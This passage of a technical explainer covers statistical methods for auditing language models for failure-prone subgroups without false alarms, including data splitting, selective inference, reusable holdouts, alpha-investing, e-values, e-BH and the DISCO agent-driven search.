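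New responses to the old prompts are not enough, because they remove the chance variation in how the model responded but not in which prompts the group contained. If the model always gives the same verdict on a given prompt, the worst of the 100 groups will show the same 11% however often the evaluator repeats the test.

New prompts cost money, especially when experts write them, and none are available when an audit uses a fixed benchmark or a log of past incidents.

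### Setting part of the data aside

An evaluator who can't collect more data can split the existing data, search one part for a subgroup, and test that subgroup on the other part. *Optimal Inference After Model Selection* (Fithian, Sun and Taylor, 2014) traces this idea back at least to 1975 and notes that geneticists routinely find candidate genes in one group of people and confirm them in another. The search can take any form, including reading transcripts and following hunches, and the final test needs no special formula. However, splitting leaves less data for both the search and the test.

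Splitting the data can substantially reduce the chance of detecting a bad subgroup. Suppose that 10,000 prompts form 40 subgroups of 250, and that the model fails on 6% of prompts in one subgroup and 2% in the others. An evaluator who lists all 40 in advance and tests them on all the data with Bonferroni's rule will flag the bad subgroup 64% of the time. An evaluator who searches half the prompts and tests only the subgroup with the highest failure rate on the other half will flag it about 48% of the time. The bad subgroup has the highest failure rate in the first half in about 63% of audits, and the test on its remaining 125 prompts then flags it 77% of the time. Splitting is therefore a poor substitute for a list that the evaluator could have written in advance. It is more useful for open-ended searches, where nobody can say how many subgroups were considered.

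The two parts must also be independent, so the evaluator should divide prompts, not responses. If both parts contain responses to the same prompts, a group that shows 11% by chance in the first part can show it again in the second, and the test may seem to confirm a difference that does not exist. Paraphrases, translations and prompts from one template can cause the same problem, so each such family should stay in one part. The 6,000 prompts in *IndicSafe*, for example, are translations that form only 500 families.

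Sometimes the evaluator has only one number per subgroup, such as a published average score, and so has no individual results to split. Neufeld and colleagues describe *data thinning* for this case. If a score Y is normally distributed with a known standard error σ, the evaluator draws a random number ζ from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ/2. The search then uses Y/2 + ζ and the test uses Y/2 − ζ. These two numbers are independent, and each carries half the information in Y. The method works like splitting the data in half, but it requires Y to be normally distributed and σ to be known.

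### Correcting for the selection rule

*Conditional selective inference* lets an evaluator find a subgroup and test it on the same data, if an explicit rule selected the subgroup. Fithian and colleagues sum up the principle as "The answer must be valid, given that the question was asked." The p-value is therefore calculated over only the possible datasets in which the rule would have selected that subgroup.

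Suppose an evaluator reports a subgroup only if its z-score, the number of standard errors by which its failure rate exceeds the reference, is above 3. One subgroup scores 3.2. If its true rate equals the reference, a score of at least 3.2 has a probability of about 0.0007, which is the ordinary p-value. But a sound subgroup gets reported only when it scores above 3, which has a probability of about 0.00135. The p-value given selection is

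P(Z ≥ 3.2) / P(Z > 3) = 0.00069 / 0.00135 = 0.51

Among subgroups that have no real problem but pass the threshold, about half would score 3.2 or higher. A score of 3.2 is therefore no evidence of a problem beyond the fact that the subgroup was selected, but a higher score would be.

| z-score | Ordinary p-value | p-value given a score above 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 0.0007 | 0.51 |
| 3.5 | 0.0002 | 0.17 |
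| 3.82 | 0.00007 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.0000003 | 0.0002 |

A lower threshold for choosing which effects to test also distorts the ordinary test. Fithian and colleagues consider scientists who test an effect only if its z-score is above 1 or below −1, and call it significant if the z-score is above 1.96 or below −1.96. When the tested effects don't exist, 16% of them come out significant instead of 5%. Raising the cutoff from 1.96 to 2.41 restores the 5% rate.

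For passes and failures, the evaluator can use exact binomial probabilities in the same ratio. Suppose an audit reports only subgroups with at least 14 failures in 300 prompts, the reference rate is 2%, and one subgroup has 15 failures. The ordinary p-value is 0.0012, but the probability of 14 or more failures is 0.0033, so the conditional p-value is 0.38. The subgroup would have needed 17 failures for a conditional p-value below 0.05. Exact probabilities are preferable here because Fithian and colleagues warn that a normal approximation that works well in general can be poor after conditioning on a high threshold.

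If the rule is to report the worst subgroup, the runner-up's score replaces the threshold. With independent subgroups and top two scores of 3.2 and 3.0, the conditional p-value is again 0.51. If the runner-up scored 1.5 instead, the p-value would be 0.01. The formula does not include the number of subgroups, because the runner-up's score already reflects how high scores could get by chance in that audit.

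Conditional intervals are less precise for borderline cases. For the subgroup that scored 3.2 against a threshold of 3, an ordinary 95% interval for the true excess runs from 1.2 to 5.2 standard errors. The conditional interval runs from about 15 standard errors below the reference to 4.7 above it, so the evaluator learns almost nothing from it. Neufeld and colleagues cite a proof that fully conditional intervals of this kind have infinite average width. For scores far above the threshold, the conditional and ordinary intervals are almost the same.

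The method also requires working out which data sets would have led to the same selection. Statisticians have done this for several standard procedures, including regression trees and some kinds of clustering, and Fithian and colleagues cite a 2015 review by Taylor and Tibshirani for further applications. When the search is a program too complicated to analyze, *Inference after black box selection* (2019) proposes rerunning the program on slightly altered copies of the data to learn how the probability of selection changes. This could work for an automated slice search, but not for a subgroup someone noticed while reading transcripts, because nobody can rerun that search.

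*Data carving* combines splitting and conditioning. The evaluator selects a subgroup using one part of the data, then tests it using all the data, conditional on that selection. Suppose the evaluator again selects subgroups that score above 3, and one scores 4 in the search half and 1.5 in the other half. A split uses only the 1.5, for a p-value of 0.067. Carving also counts how far the first score exceeded the threshold. Among sound subgroups that score above 3 in the search half, only 1.7% have scores that total at least 5.5 across the two halves, so the p-value is 0.017. Fithian and colleagues showed that carving is more powerful than splitting under general conditions, but Neufeld and colleagues note that software for it is not readily available.

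A conditional test does not account for the number of subgroups reported, so the evaluator should still apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure or Holm's rule to the conditional p-values.

### Covering every candidate

The fourth remedy is to use bounds or p-values that are simultaneously valid for every subgroup the search could have chosen. Evaluators can then choose among these subgroups however they like, even by reading the results and picking the most worrying one. Bonferroni's rule gives such bounds and p-values for a list of subgroups, and the simulated maxima of a scan give them for windows or combinations of attributes. The bounds get wider and the p-values larger as the number of candidates grows, and the evaluator must be able to define every candidate.

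Covering every candidate can give a very different answer from conditioning. If the subgroup that scored 3.2 was one of 40, Bonferroni's rule gives it a p-value of 40 × 0.0007, or about 0.03, compared with 0.51 for the conditional test. The conditional test doesn't count passing the threshold as evidence, even though passing is surprising with only 40 candidates. With 1,000 candidates, the Bonferroni p-value would be 0.69. Covering every candidate is therefore better for a short list, and conditioning becomes more attractive when the list is very long and the selected subgroup scores far above its threshold.

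In a simulation by Neufeld and colleagues with one truly high value, Bonferroni-corrected 90% intervals covered the selected value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when noise had put the wrong candidate first. An evaluator who relies on such intervals can therefore be overconfident when an audit has picked the wrong subgroup. Neufeld and colleagues prefer conditional guarantees for this reason, but acknowledge that these guarantees can leave almost no power.

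### Using held-out data more than once

Held-out data protect against selection bias only as long as they don't influence the hypothesis. As Vitaly Feldman wrote for IBM Research (2015), analysts rarely use a holdout set only once. An evaluator may test a subgroup description on it, get a disappointing result, rewrite the description and test again. After a few rounds, the hypothesis is partly based on the held-out data.

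Very little information has to leak for this to matter. Suppose prompts have 25 independent yes-or-no attributes, each true of half the prompts and unrelated to failure. For each attribute, the evaluator uses the held-out data only to check whether failures are more common with or without it. The evaluator then gives each prompt a risk score by counting how many of its 25 values are on the side with more failures. On the same held-out data, this score will appear to predict failure at about four standard errors, with an ordinary p-value of roughly 0.00003.

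Correcting for 26 tests would raise that p-value only to about 0.0008. But the 25 answers selected one risk score out of 2²⁵ (about 34 million) possible scores, and a valid correction has to cover all of those scores.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, offer a way to limit the leak. The evaluator never sees the held-out data and instead sends questions to a program, such as the failure rate in a proposed subgroup. The program works as follows:

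1. Calculate the answer in both the search data and the held-out data.
2. If the two answers agree to within a threshold, return the one from the search data.
3. If they don't, return the held-out answer with a little random noise added, and deduct one from a limited budget of such answers.

Suppose the threshold is four percentage points. If a slice has a failure rate of 20% in the search data and 6% in the held-out data, the program returns roughly 6%, and the evaluator learns that the high rate in the search data was mostly due to chance. If the rates are 7% and 6%, the program returns the 7% that the evaluator already knew.

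KDnuggets' *Big Idea To Avoid Overfitting* (2015) summarizes the two principles behind this. The program should reveal nothing about the held-out data unless the analyst has overfitted, and it should add noise to any answer that does reveal something. In the example with 25 attributes, the individual differences are all close to zero in both data sets, so the program returns only answers from the search data. The evaluator would build the risk score from noise in the search data, but could still use the held-out data to detect this.

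The noise comes from differential privacy, a set of techniques for publishing statistics without revealing any one person's record. According to *Guilt-Free Interactive Data Analysis*, it lets analysts reuse a holdout set "a great many times" even when each question depends on earlier answers. *New algorithm aimed at combating science's reproducibility problem* (2015) reports that in one test, the tool correctly identified the 20 variables that were really related to the outcome. It can also warn users when they are exhausting a data set.

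This method works poorly for small subgroups. The noise has to hide the effect of any one prompt, and in a subgroup with 100 held-out prompts, one verdict changes the failure rate by one percentage point. Noise large enough to hide that could also hide a real rise from 2% to 4%. An evaluator with a few candidate subgroups and rare failures will usually do better to test each subgroup once on unused data.

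### A pipeline that writes and tests its own hypotheses

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026), by Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, combines an open-ended search with a held-out test. It compares two versions of a model, but an evaluator could build a subgroup search along the same lines:

1. Group related prompts, using existing categories or clusters of embeddings.
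2. Collect responses from both models to the same prompts.
3. Divide each group's prompts into two parts, keeping all responses to a prompt together.
4. Show a language model 20 responses from each version, all from the first part, and have it describe how the versions differ.
5. Give a second language model this description and one response from the second part, without saying which version wrote it. The second model rates from 0 to 100 how well the response fits each version's description.
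6. Test whether the ratings separate the two versions, and apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at 0.05 to all the hypotheses for a set of prompts.

The AUC measures the separation as the probability that a random response from the first version gets a higher rating than a random one from the second. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. API costs were about nine cents per hypothesis.

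To check whether the pipeline finds known differences, Pope and colleagues told one copy of a Gemini model to answer as a persona, such as a Buddhist, a narcissist or someone interested in music. They tested 36 personas, with four runs each, and wrote the hypotheses for each persona from prompts about the other 35. On average, 34.6 of the 35 hypotheses passed the test, with an AUC of 0.94. In every run, at least one of them named the persona.

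However, only about 65% of the prompt groups produced a hypothesis that named it. Roughly a third of the groups therefore yielded a statement that passed a blinded test on held-out data but missed the actual cause. These statements still had an average AUC of 0.90, because they described related traits that also distinguished the two copies. (Another language model decided which hypotheses matched, and it agreed with two human raters about as often as they agreed with each other.)

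The pipeline was also applied to three real modifications. Distillation trained a Llama model on another model's reasoning, knowledge editing changed ten facts inside a model, and unlearning was meant to remove knowledge of Harry Potter. The table gives the number of hypotheses that passed, averaged over three runs.

| Prompts | Hypotheses per run | Distillation | Knowledge editing | Unlearning |
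|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personality and values | 135 | 108 | 41 | 0 |
| Sentence completion (BOLD) | 50 | 25.3 | 37.3 | 10 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 15 | 12.7 | 12.7 | 0.7 |

Some of the side effects would have been hard to guess. After the ten edits, one of which involved the capital of Albania, the model often digressed into Albanian and Soviet politics when asked about entertainers. A conventional yes-or-no benchmark showed almost no change. The model that had unlearned Harry Potter more often wrote incomplete or error-filled sentences.

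No hypotheses passed for unlearning, which suggests that the pipeline doesn't produce false differences on every run, but the model's expressed values may still have changed. With 135 hypotheses and 400 ratings for each, the first hypothesis to pass needs an AUC of about 0.60. The differences that passed on sentence completion averaged 0.59, so the pipeline could easily have missed effects of that size on the personality prompts.

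The results also depend on the model that gives the ratings. When Pope and colleagues replaced it with two others, the average number of knowledge-editing hypotheses that passed fell from 29.3 to 14.0 with one and 16.7 with the other. The TruthfulQA results probably rest on less evidence than readers would expect from the number of ratings. The 817 questions are split into 15 groups, with only about 54 questions per group, so the hundreds of ratings include many responses to the same question.

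A description that passes the test helps to tell the two versions apart, but parts of it may still be false. If a hypothesis says that the new version is more formal and more willing to give dangerous doses, it could pass because of the difference in formality alone. An evaluator should split such a hypothesis into separate claims and test each one. The same applies to subgroups, since "distressed users who ask about medication" may have a high failure rate only because all medication questions do.

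### When the winner's curse changes the conclusion

Researchers who compare language models face the same problem when they try many prompts or versions and report the best. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem for 11 open models on mathematics and law questions. A tuning program generated many candidate prompts for each model, and the simplest way to report the result was to use the best candidate's score on the evaluation questions.

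Their alternative, SIREN, freezes the list of candidates and divides the evaluation questions in half ten times. Each time, it uses one half to set a weight for every candidate and the other half to score them. SIREN then averages the results and calculates a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the weights. On mathematics, with prompts from a random search, the best candidate's score was 3.1 percentage points above the reference value on average. The estimate from a single split was 1.5 points above it, and SIREN's was within 0.01 points. SIREN correctly indicated whether tuning had improved on the default prompt in 42 of 44 cases, compared with 21 for the best candidate's score.

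These figures favor SIREN because the reference value uses SIREN's own weighting rule. With the default settings, a candidate with 35% accuracy gets only about 5% more weight than one with 30%. The result is close to a plain average over all the candidates, so it has little selection bias because it involves little selection. An evaluator who used these weights on subgroups would average the worst one nearly equally with all the others. Selecting and scoring on separate prompts is still sound, but the evaluator should report the rate for the selected subgroup itself.

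The correction also mattered less when the real differences were clearer. For law questions and a more systematic tuning program, the best candidate's score was only 1.0 point too high, and both methods got the direction right in 40 of 44 cases.

In some comparisons, the winner's curse makes false alarms *less* likely. Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, consider a developer who picks the best of several models on a set of questions, trains it further, and wants to know whether the update helped. The chosen model's score on those questions includes good luck, which the updated model only partly inherits. In their experiments, this luck raised the chosen model's score by 1.3 to 3.3 percentage points, and reusing the questions made updates look 1.1 to 1.8 points worse than they were.

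Chen and Li proved that an exact test on reused questions keeps the chance of approving a useless update at or below 5%, provided that the questions are independent and the developer chooses the training recipe before seeing results on them. The test counts the questions that only one of the two models answers correctly and compares the split with fair coin tosses. Because the old model's answers already exist, reusing questions allows up to twice as many comparisons on the same budget. In 112 earlier experiments in which the update had helped, a test that combined old questions with some new ones approved 99 updates, while a test on new questions alone approved 86. In two later benchmarks, neither test led to clearly better accuracy.

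The bias works in the opposite direction when an evaluator picks the *worst* subgroup and then checks a fix. The old model's failures in that subgroup are partly due to bad luck, so a fix that does nothing will tend to look successful. In the audit with 100 identical groups, the worst group's failure rate would appear to fall from 11% to 5% when the evaluator tested such a fix on new prompts. The evaluator should run both the old and new models on those prompts. By the same logic, a finding that an update made the worst subgroup worse is more credible than it looks.

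Readers of published results often don't know how many candidates the researchers tried. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculate how many hidden attempts a claim could survive. A report that Meta had privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 before one release prompted their work. They examined 394 gaps between neighboring models on a public leaderboard and found that 391 were too small to be significant even without any correction, so hidden selection could change the verdict on only the other three.

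The same calculation works for a reported subgroup. A flag with an ordinary p-value of 0.0007 is still significant under Bonferroni's rule at the 5% level if the researchers looked at no more than about 70 subgroups. If they had data on 12 languages and 20 topics, they could have looked at 240 language-topic combinations, so the reader should ask how they chose this one.

Bonferroni's rule is too strict when the candidates resemble one another. Yang and Chen calculate that 27 related variants need the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how strongly the scores being compared are correlated. In one family of models, the correlation was 0.90 for individual answers but only 0.46 for overall leaderboard scores, so using the 0.90 figure when comparing leaderboard scores would correct too little.

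## Testing while new hypotheses keep arriving

An AI agent can search for failure modes without a list of candidates. The agent proposes a hypothesis, such as "the model fails more often on questions about stopping a medicine", writes prompts to test it, sends them to the model and reads the responses. It collects more evidence on the same hypothesis or proposes another. If the model seems to do badly on medical questions in Swahili, the agent may try medical questions in Khmer next. It stops when the budget runs out or when the results look convincing.

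The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH) doesn't fit such a search, because its thresholds depend on the length of the list, and an agent that chooses when to stop can stop while the list is still short. Suppose that the model has no failure modes, the tests are independent, and the agent reapplies BH with a target of 10% after every test and stops at its first flag. The kth test produces a flag whenever its p-value is at most 0.10/k, so the probability of a false flag within 50 tests is at least

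1 − (1 − 0.10/1) × (1 − 0.10/2) × … × (1 − 0.10/50) ≈ 37%

Checking a single hypothesis repeatedly as data come in causes the same problem. An agent that never stops checking an ordinary p-value will eventually find it significant, even if nothing is wrong. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) simulated a leaderboard of six equally accurate models and examined it 200 times as results arrived. Methods designed to be wrong 5% of the time made at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of runs.

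Any correction also needs a complete record of what the agent tried. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, typical pipelines do not record the comparisons that the agent discards without reporting them. The evaluator's software should therefore log every hypothesis automatically, including those the agent abandons after one disappointing batch.

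### A budget of permitted error

The simplest method for an open-ended list is *alpha-spending*. The evaluator chooses a total, such as 5%, and assigns part of it to each test as its significance level. The levels never add up to more than 5%, so the probability of any false flag is at most 5%. *Dynamic Algorithms for Online Multiple Testing* (2020) describes this as a form of Bonferroni's rule. Its weakness is "alpha-death", in which the levels shrink until the tests can hardly detect anything. If the evaluator assigns half of what remains to each new test, the first test has a level of 2.5% and the tenth has a level of about 0.005%.

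Foster and Stine's *Alpha-Investing* lets discoveries replenish the budget. *Generalized Alpha Investing* (2013) gives the rule as a formula. If W is the current budget and the agent runs a test at level a, the new budget is

W − a/(1 − a) if the test produces no flag, and W + ω if it does

The reward ω can be as large as the target error rate α. The agent can choose each level based on all earlier results, as long as the budget can't become negative. Suppose that α and ω are 0.10, the starting budget is 0.09, and the agent always risks half of its current budget.

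| Test | Budget before | Level | p-value | Flag | Budget after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0900 | 0.043 | 0.31 | No | 0.0450 |
| 2 | 0.0450 | 0.022 | 0.08 | No | 0.0225 |
| 3 | 0.0225 | 0.011 | 0.004 | Yes | 0.1225 |
| 4 | 0.1225 | 0.058 | 0.03 | Yes | 0.2225 |

Without the discovery in the third test, the fourth would have had a level of 0.0056, so its p-value of 0.03 would not have led to a flag. The order of the tests therefore matters, and the agent should start with the most promising hypotheses. *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (2016) applies the method to people who choose each test after seeing the previous result and who must stop when the budget reaches zero. Slice Finder, which also uses alpha-investing, starts with the largest slices.

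An agent that finds one severe failure mode could exploit the rewards by testing ten rewordings of it, then using the ten rewards to test doubtful hypotheses at lenient significance levels. Most of the flags would still be correct, but flags for the doubtful hypotheses would be wrong much more often than the overall error rate suggests. An evaluator can prevent this by giving no reward for near-duplicates.

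Foster and Stine's guarantee also covers a weaker quantity than the false discovery rate. The *marginal* false discovery rate is

expected number of false flags / (expected number of flags + η)

where η is a constant, 0.9 in the example (the starting budget is α × η). Suppose that half of all audits produce one flag, which is false, and the other half produce 99 true ones. The marginal rate is 0.5/50.9, or about 1%, but the false discovery rate is 50%, because in half of the audits every flag is false. *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (2016) notes that the two can differ greatly when results vary a lot between audits.

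*On Online Control of False Discovery Rate* (2015) presents two rules, LOND and LORD, that control the false discovery rate itself when the tests are independent. Under LOND, the evaluator fixes a series of significance levels that add up to the target rate, then multiplies each level by one plus the number of flags so far.

Under all these rules, each hypothesis gets one test and one decision. An agent that gets a p-value of 0.06 can't collect 50 more prompts and recalculate, because that would be a second test of the same hypothesis.

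### Evidence as betting returns

E-values let the agent keep adding evidence. An *e-value* is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 when the null hypothesis holds, and it can be read as the return on a $1 bet against that hypothesis. Suppose the null hypothesis is that a subgroup's failure rate is at most 2%, and the agent bets that it is 6%. Each failure multiplies the agent's money by 0.06/0.02, or 3, and each pass multiplies it by 0.94/0.98, or about 0.96. If the true rate is 2%, the average return on each dollar is

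0.02 × (0.06/0.02) + 0.98 × (0.94/0.98) = 1

so the agent can't expect to profit. If the true rate is 6%, the average return is $1.08 per prompt.

A batch of 50 prompts with four failures turns $1 into about $12. A second batch of 50 with three failures multiplies this by 3.8, to about $45. If the second batch had only one failure, it would multiply the $12 by 0.39, leaving less than $5.

The agent can decide after any response whether to continue. If the null hypothesis holds, the probability of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most 1 in 20, because otherwise an agent that stopped at $20 would profit on average. More generally, the probability of ever reaching 1/α is at most α, a result known as *Ville's inequality*. For a single hypothesis, the evaluator can therefore raise a flag at the 5% level as soon as the e-value reaches 20, however often the agent has checked it.

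Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, explain when it is valid to combine e-values. Averaging them is always valid. Multiplying two is valid if the second still has an expected value of at most 1 under the null hypothesis, whatever the value of the first. Batches of new, independently drawn prompts meet this condition, but a second set of responses to the same prompts may not.

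E-values and p-values can be converted into each other, at a cost. Dividing 1 by an e-value gives a valid p-value, so the e-value of 12 becomes a p-value of 0.08. The exact binomial test gave 0.018 for the same four failures in 50, but that p-value is valid only if the evaluator fixed the number of prompts in advance. In the other direction, 1/p is not a valid e-value, because its expected value is infinite. Madras and colleagues use

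e = κ × p^(κ − 1)

with a constant κ between 0 and 1 that the evaluator chooses in advance. When κ is 0.5, a p-value of 0.018 becomes an e-value of 3.7, less than a third of what the direct bet earned. An evaluator who is counting failures should therefore bet on them directly. The conversion is more useful when an agent mixes several kinds of standard test.

### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure for e-values

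Wang and Ramdas's version of BH, known as *e-BH*, takes K hypotheses and sorts their e-values from largest to smallest. It finds the largest k for which the kth e-value is at least

K / (α × k)

and flags the k hypotheses with the largest e-values. Suppose that α is 0.10 and an agent has tested ten hypotheses, with e-values of 140, 60, 35, 20 and six values below 10.

| Rank | e-value | Threshold with 10 hypotheses | Threshold with 40 hypotheses |
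|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | 100 | 400 |
| 2 | 60 | 50 | 200 |
| 3 | 35 | 33.3 | 133.3 |
| 4 | 20 | 25 | 100 |

With K equal to 10, e-BH flags the first three. But the evaluator has to fix K before the search, so if the budget allows 40 hypotheses, K must be 40. Every threshold is then four times as high, and e-BH flags none of the ten, because the 30 hypotheses that the agent never proposed count as if it had tested them and lost every bet.

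*A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) outlines the proof, which is even shorter than the one for BH. If e-BH raises R flags, each flagged hypothesis has an e-value of at least K/(αR). Each false flag adds 1/R to the false discovery proportion, and 1/R is at most α/K times the flagged hypothesis's e-value. The expected e-value of a sound subgroup is at most 1, so each sound subgroup adds at most α/K to the false discovery rate. There are at most K sound subgroups, so the total is at most α.

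This argument doesn't require the e-values to be independent, so an agent can test Swahili prompts, Swahili medical prompts and Khmer medical prompts without the assumptions about correlation that BH needs. But the proof does require K to be fixed. Suppose that for the kth hypothesis the agent makes an all-or-nothing bet that pays 10 × k dollars with probability 1/(10 × k) if the subgroup is sound. The agent stops at its first win, and the evaluator sets K to the number of hypotheses tested so far. The winning e-value then exactly meets the first threshold, and the probability of a false flag within 50 hypotheses is the same 37% as before.

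The procedure is also conservative. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) reports that the procedure's false discovery rate is often far below the target, which reduces its power. Wang and Ramdas recover some of the lost power by "boosting", which multiplies the e-values by a factor of at least 1 before applying the rule. Boosting requires some knowledge of how the e-values are distributed when the null hypothesis holds.

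### One bet against the whole model

In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) test the single hypothesis that the model has no failure mode, so they don't have to count hypotheses. They define a failure mode as a subgroup that makes up at least a set share of inputs, such as 5%, and on which the model's average score is below a threshold. The auditor can bet against a different subgroup at every step, but all winnings and losses go into one account. If the account grows from $1 to $20, the evaluator can conclude at the 5% significance level that a failure mode exists. This result does not identify the subgroup, so confirming that a particular subgroup is a failure mode requires a separate test.

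One of their experiments used a language model that extracts facts about patients' circumstances, such as unstable housing, from clinical notes. The model agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across the 28 categories. The auditor was a program that retrained itself after each label, without access to the category names. It still learned to sample mainly from the categories where the model was least accurate, and the correlation between a category's accuracy and how often the program sampled it was −0.84.

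Zhou and colleagues report that an audit can sometimes reach a conclusion with as few as 20 observations. That speed depends on high error rates. If accuracy in some category is 58%, the required level is 83%, and the auditor bets on 63%, the money typically grows by 18% per observation and reaches $20 after about 18 observations. In the earlier bet on a failure rate of 6% instead of 2%, the money grows by less than 3% per prompt and takes more than 100 prompts to reach $20.

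### How DISCO adapts to the number of hypotheses

An evaluator who wants to know which hypotheses are true needs a way around the fixed K. Madras and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed one. Their method, DISCO (Discovery through Iterative Search with COarsened *e*-processes), works as follows:

1. A language model, the selector, chooses an existing hypothesis or proposes a new one.
2. If the hypothesis is new, an agent commits to a statistical test and a reference rate before seeing any responses.
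3. A separate call to a language model writes a batch of prompts. It receives the hypothesis and the earlier prompts for it, but no results.
4. The target model responds, an automatic judge labels the responses, and the agent calculates a p-value.
5. The program converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies it into the hypothesis's running total.
6. If the total reaches a set maximum, or the hypothesis has had its maximum number of batches, the program freezes the hypothesis and the selector can't return to it.
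7. When the query budget runs out, the program applies e-BH with K equal to the number of hypotheses actually tested.

The last step is valid only because DISCO limits the information the selector receives. The selector gets each hypothesis's text, its number of batches and a coarse label for its e-value, such as "weak", "moderate" or "strong", but not the responses or the exact value. K can therefore depend on the labels but not on where an e-value falls within its label's range. For a sound hypothesis, the evaluator can simulate the average e-value within each range, and this average does not depend on K.

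The frozen hypotheses and coarse labels are two of DISCO's four assumptions. The third is that the p-values of sound hypotheses have a known distribution. Adding a little randomness can ensure this for whole-number counts. The fourth is that each response depends only on the current prompt. This assumption fails if earlier conversations affect the target's responses or if the developer updates the model during the audit.

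DISCO has two guarantees. The first holds before the search begins:

false discovery rate ≤ αE + MP

Here M is the largest number of hypotheses that the budget allows, and P is the probability that a sound hypothesis ever reaches the maximum e-value. E is the average e-value of sound hypotheses that never reach it, taken at the permitted number of batches that makes this average highest. The bound still depends on M, but P is usually tiny. With α at 5%, 30 possible hypotheses, κ at 0.5, a maximum e-value of 200 and three batches, P is 0.00006 and E is about 1, so the bound is 5.2%. With more aggressive bets and a maximum e-value of 50, P is 0.0026, E is 0.75 and the bound is about 12%. To get back to 5%, the evaluator has to run e-BH at a stricter level.

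The second guarantee uses the number of hypotheses and batches in the completed run. The probability that some sound hypothesis reached the maximum is at most P times the expected number of hypotheses tested. If none did, the expected share of false flags is at most α times a factor calculated from the run. The evaluator can adjust the level of e-BH to bring this bound down to the target. In DISCO's experiments, the estimated probability that a sound hypothesis reached the maximum averaged about 3%. If every flag were false whenever this happened, the overall false discovery rate could be about 13% instead of the intended 10%.

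### What the experiments found

Madras and colleagues tested DISCO on five tasks. Each asked an agent to find conditions under which a model does one of the following:

- writes a longer recipe in French than in English
- answers contested questions without hedging words such as "may"
- draws orange cats when the prompt doesn't specify a color
- draws people as right-handed
- succeeds or fails at completing the mirror image of a pattern

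Nobody has a full list of a model's true behaviors, so Madras and colleagues estimated false discovery rates by replication. For each reported hypothesis, a fresh agent wrote 100 new prompts, collected responses and calculated a p-value. A false hypothesis should have a p-value above 0.5 about half the time, so the main estimate doubles the number of p-values above 0.5 and divides by the number of hypotheses. If 4 of 20 hypotheses have p-values above 0.5, the estimate is 8/20, or 40%. A simpler estimate, the share of hypotheses with p-values above 0.05, gave similar results on average. Madras and colleagues counted a hypothesis as a true discovery if its replication p-value was 0.05 or less.

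They first tried five heuristic searches, which report whatever the agent finds convincing. These ranged from asking the target model about its own behavior to running an "investigator agent" that keeps a research log. Their estimated false discovery rates, averaged over the tasks, were about 40% or more. Individual results varied widely, and one search had a rate of 8% on the recipe task when Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran it. In one false discovery, the investigator agent reported that an image model completed fewer than 90% of half-hidden Chinese characters correctly, but in the replication the model completed 95 of 100 correctly.

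Next, they used data splitting, giving each heuristic half of its query budget to search and the other half to test its hypotheses on new prompts with e-BH. This brought the average false discovery rates down to around the 10% target or below, but reduced true discoveries by 36% on average. The table compares the investigator agent with three methods that test hypotheses during the search. True discoveries are averages per run.

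| Method | True discoveries, text | Estimated false discovery rate, text | True discoveries, images | Estimated false discovery rate, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator agent | 4.0 | 27% | 3.5 | 53% |
| Investigator agent with e-BH | 3.0 | 2% | 2.4 | 10% |
| Search like DISCO's, with K fixed at the maximum | 4.4 | 1% | 4.1 | 0% |
| Flag any hypothesis whose e-value reaches 10 | 7.9 | 1% | 5.9 | 1% |
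| DISCO | 7.1 | 0% | 6.9 | 1% |

DISCO found over 60% more true behaviors than the search with a fixed K, which supports the idea that allowing for unused hypotheses reduces the number of true discoveries. On the mirror-image task, however, DISCO averaged only 1.05 true discoveries, slightly fewer than the investigator agent with e-BH.

The rule that flags any e-value of 10 or more did about as well as DISCO in these tasks, although it does not adjust for the number of hypotheses and so limits the error rate for each one but not the false discovery rate. This may be because many of the hypotheses the agents proposed were true, leaving few that could be flagged falsely. In a simulation where true patterns were rare, the same rule exceeded the target false discovery rate at every level tested, while DISCO stayed below it. Safety failures in a well-trained model probably resemble the simulation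 more than these tasks.

Limiting the information given to the selector did not clearly hurt the search. Madras and colleagues also ran a version of DISCO that gave the selector exact e-values and summaries of the responses, which may weaken the guarantee. On the text tasks, this version averaged 5.3 true discoveries, compared with 8.9 for the version with coarse labels. On images, the two were almost equal.

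None of the five tasks measured safety failures, and the behaviors they did measure were much more common than most safety failures. For example, the reference rate was 10% for the recipe task and 33% for the hedging task. DISCO tested each hypothesis on at most three batches of 20 to 50 prompts, or 60 to 150 prompts in total. Even a single fixed-size test needs 131 prompts to detect a rise from 2% to 6% with 80% power, so a safety audit would need larger batches and a much larger budget.

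Some heuristics exceeded the 10% target even with e-BH. On the handedness task, the estimated rate was 29% for the search that asked the model about itself and 17% for the investigator agent. Madras and colleagues suggest that some of these hypotheses were too vague to test consistently. E-BH can't correct for this, because an agent can interpret a vague hypothesis one way in the test and another way in the replication. The evaluator should require each hypothesis to specify the prompts it covers, how to label the responses and the reference rate.

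The replications may also have missed errors because they used the same discovery model and target as the search. If the discovery model writes medical questions in an unusual style that makes the target fail, new prompts from the same model will reproduce the failure, which will appear to come from the medical topic in both the test and the replication. Madras and colleagues acknowledge that a result may hold only for one way of generating prompts, and leave transfer to other prompt sources for future work.

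## Choosing how strict to be and reading a clean result

DISCO's experiments aimed for a false discovery rate of 10%, but the right target for an audit depends on what happens after a flag and on how serious a missed failure would be.

### Matching the error rate to the consequence

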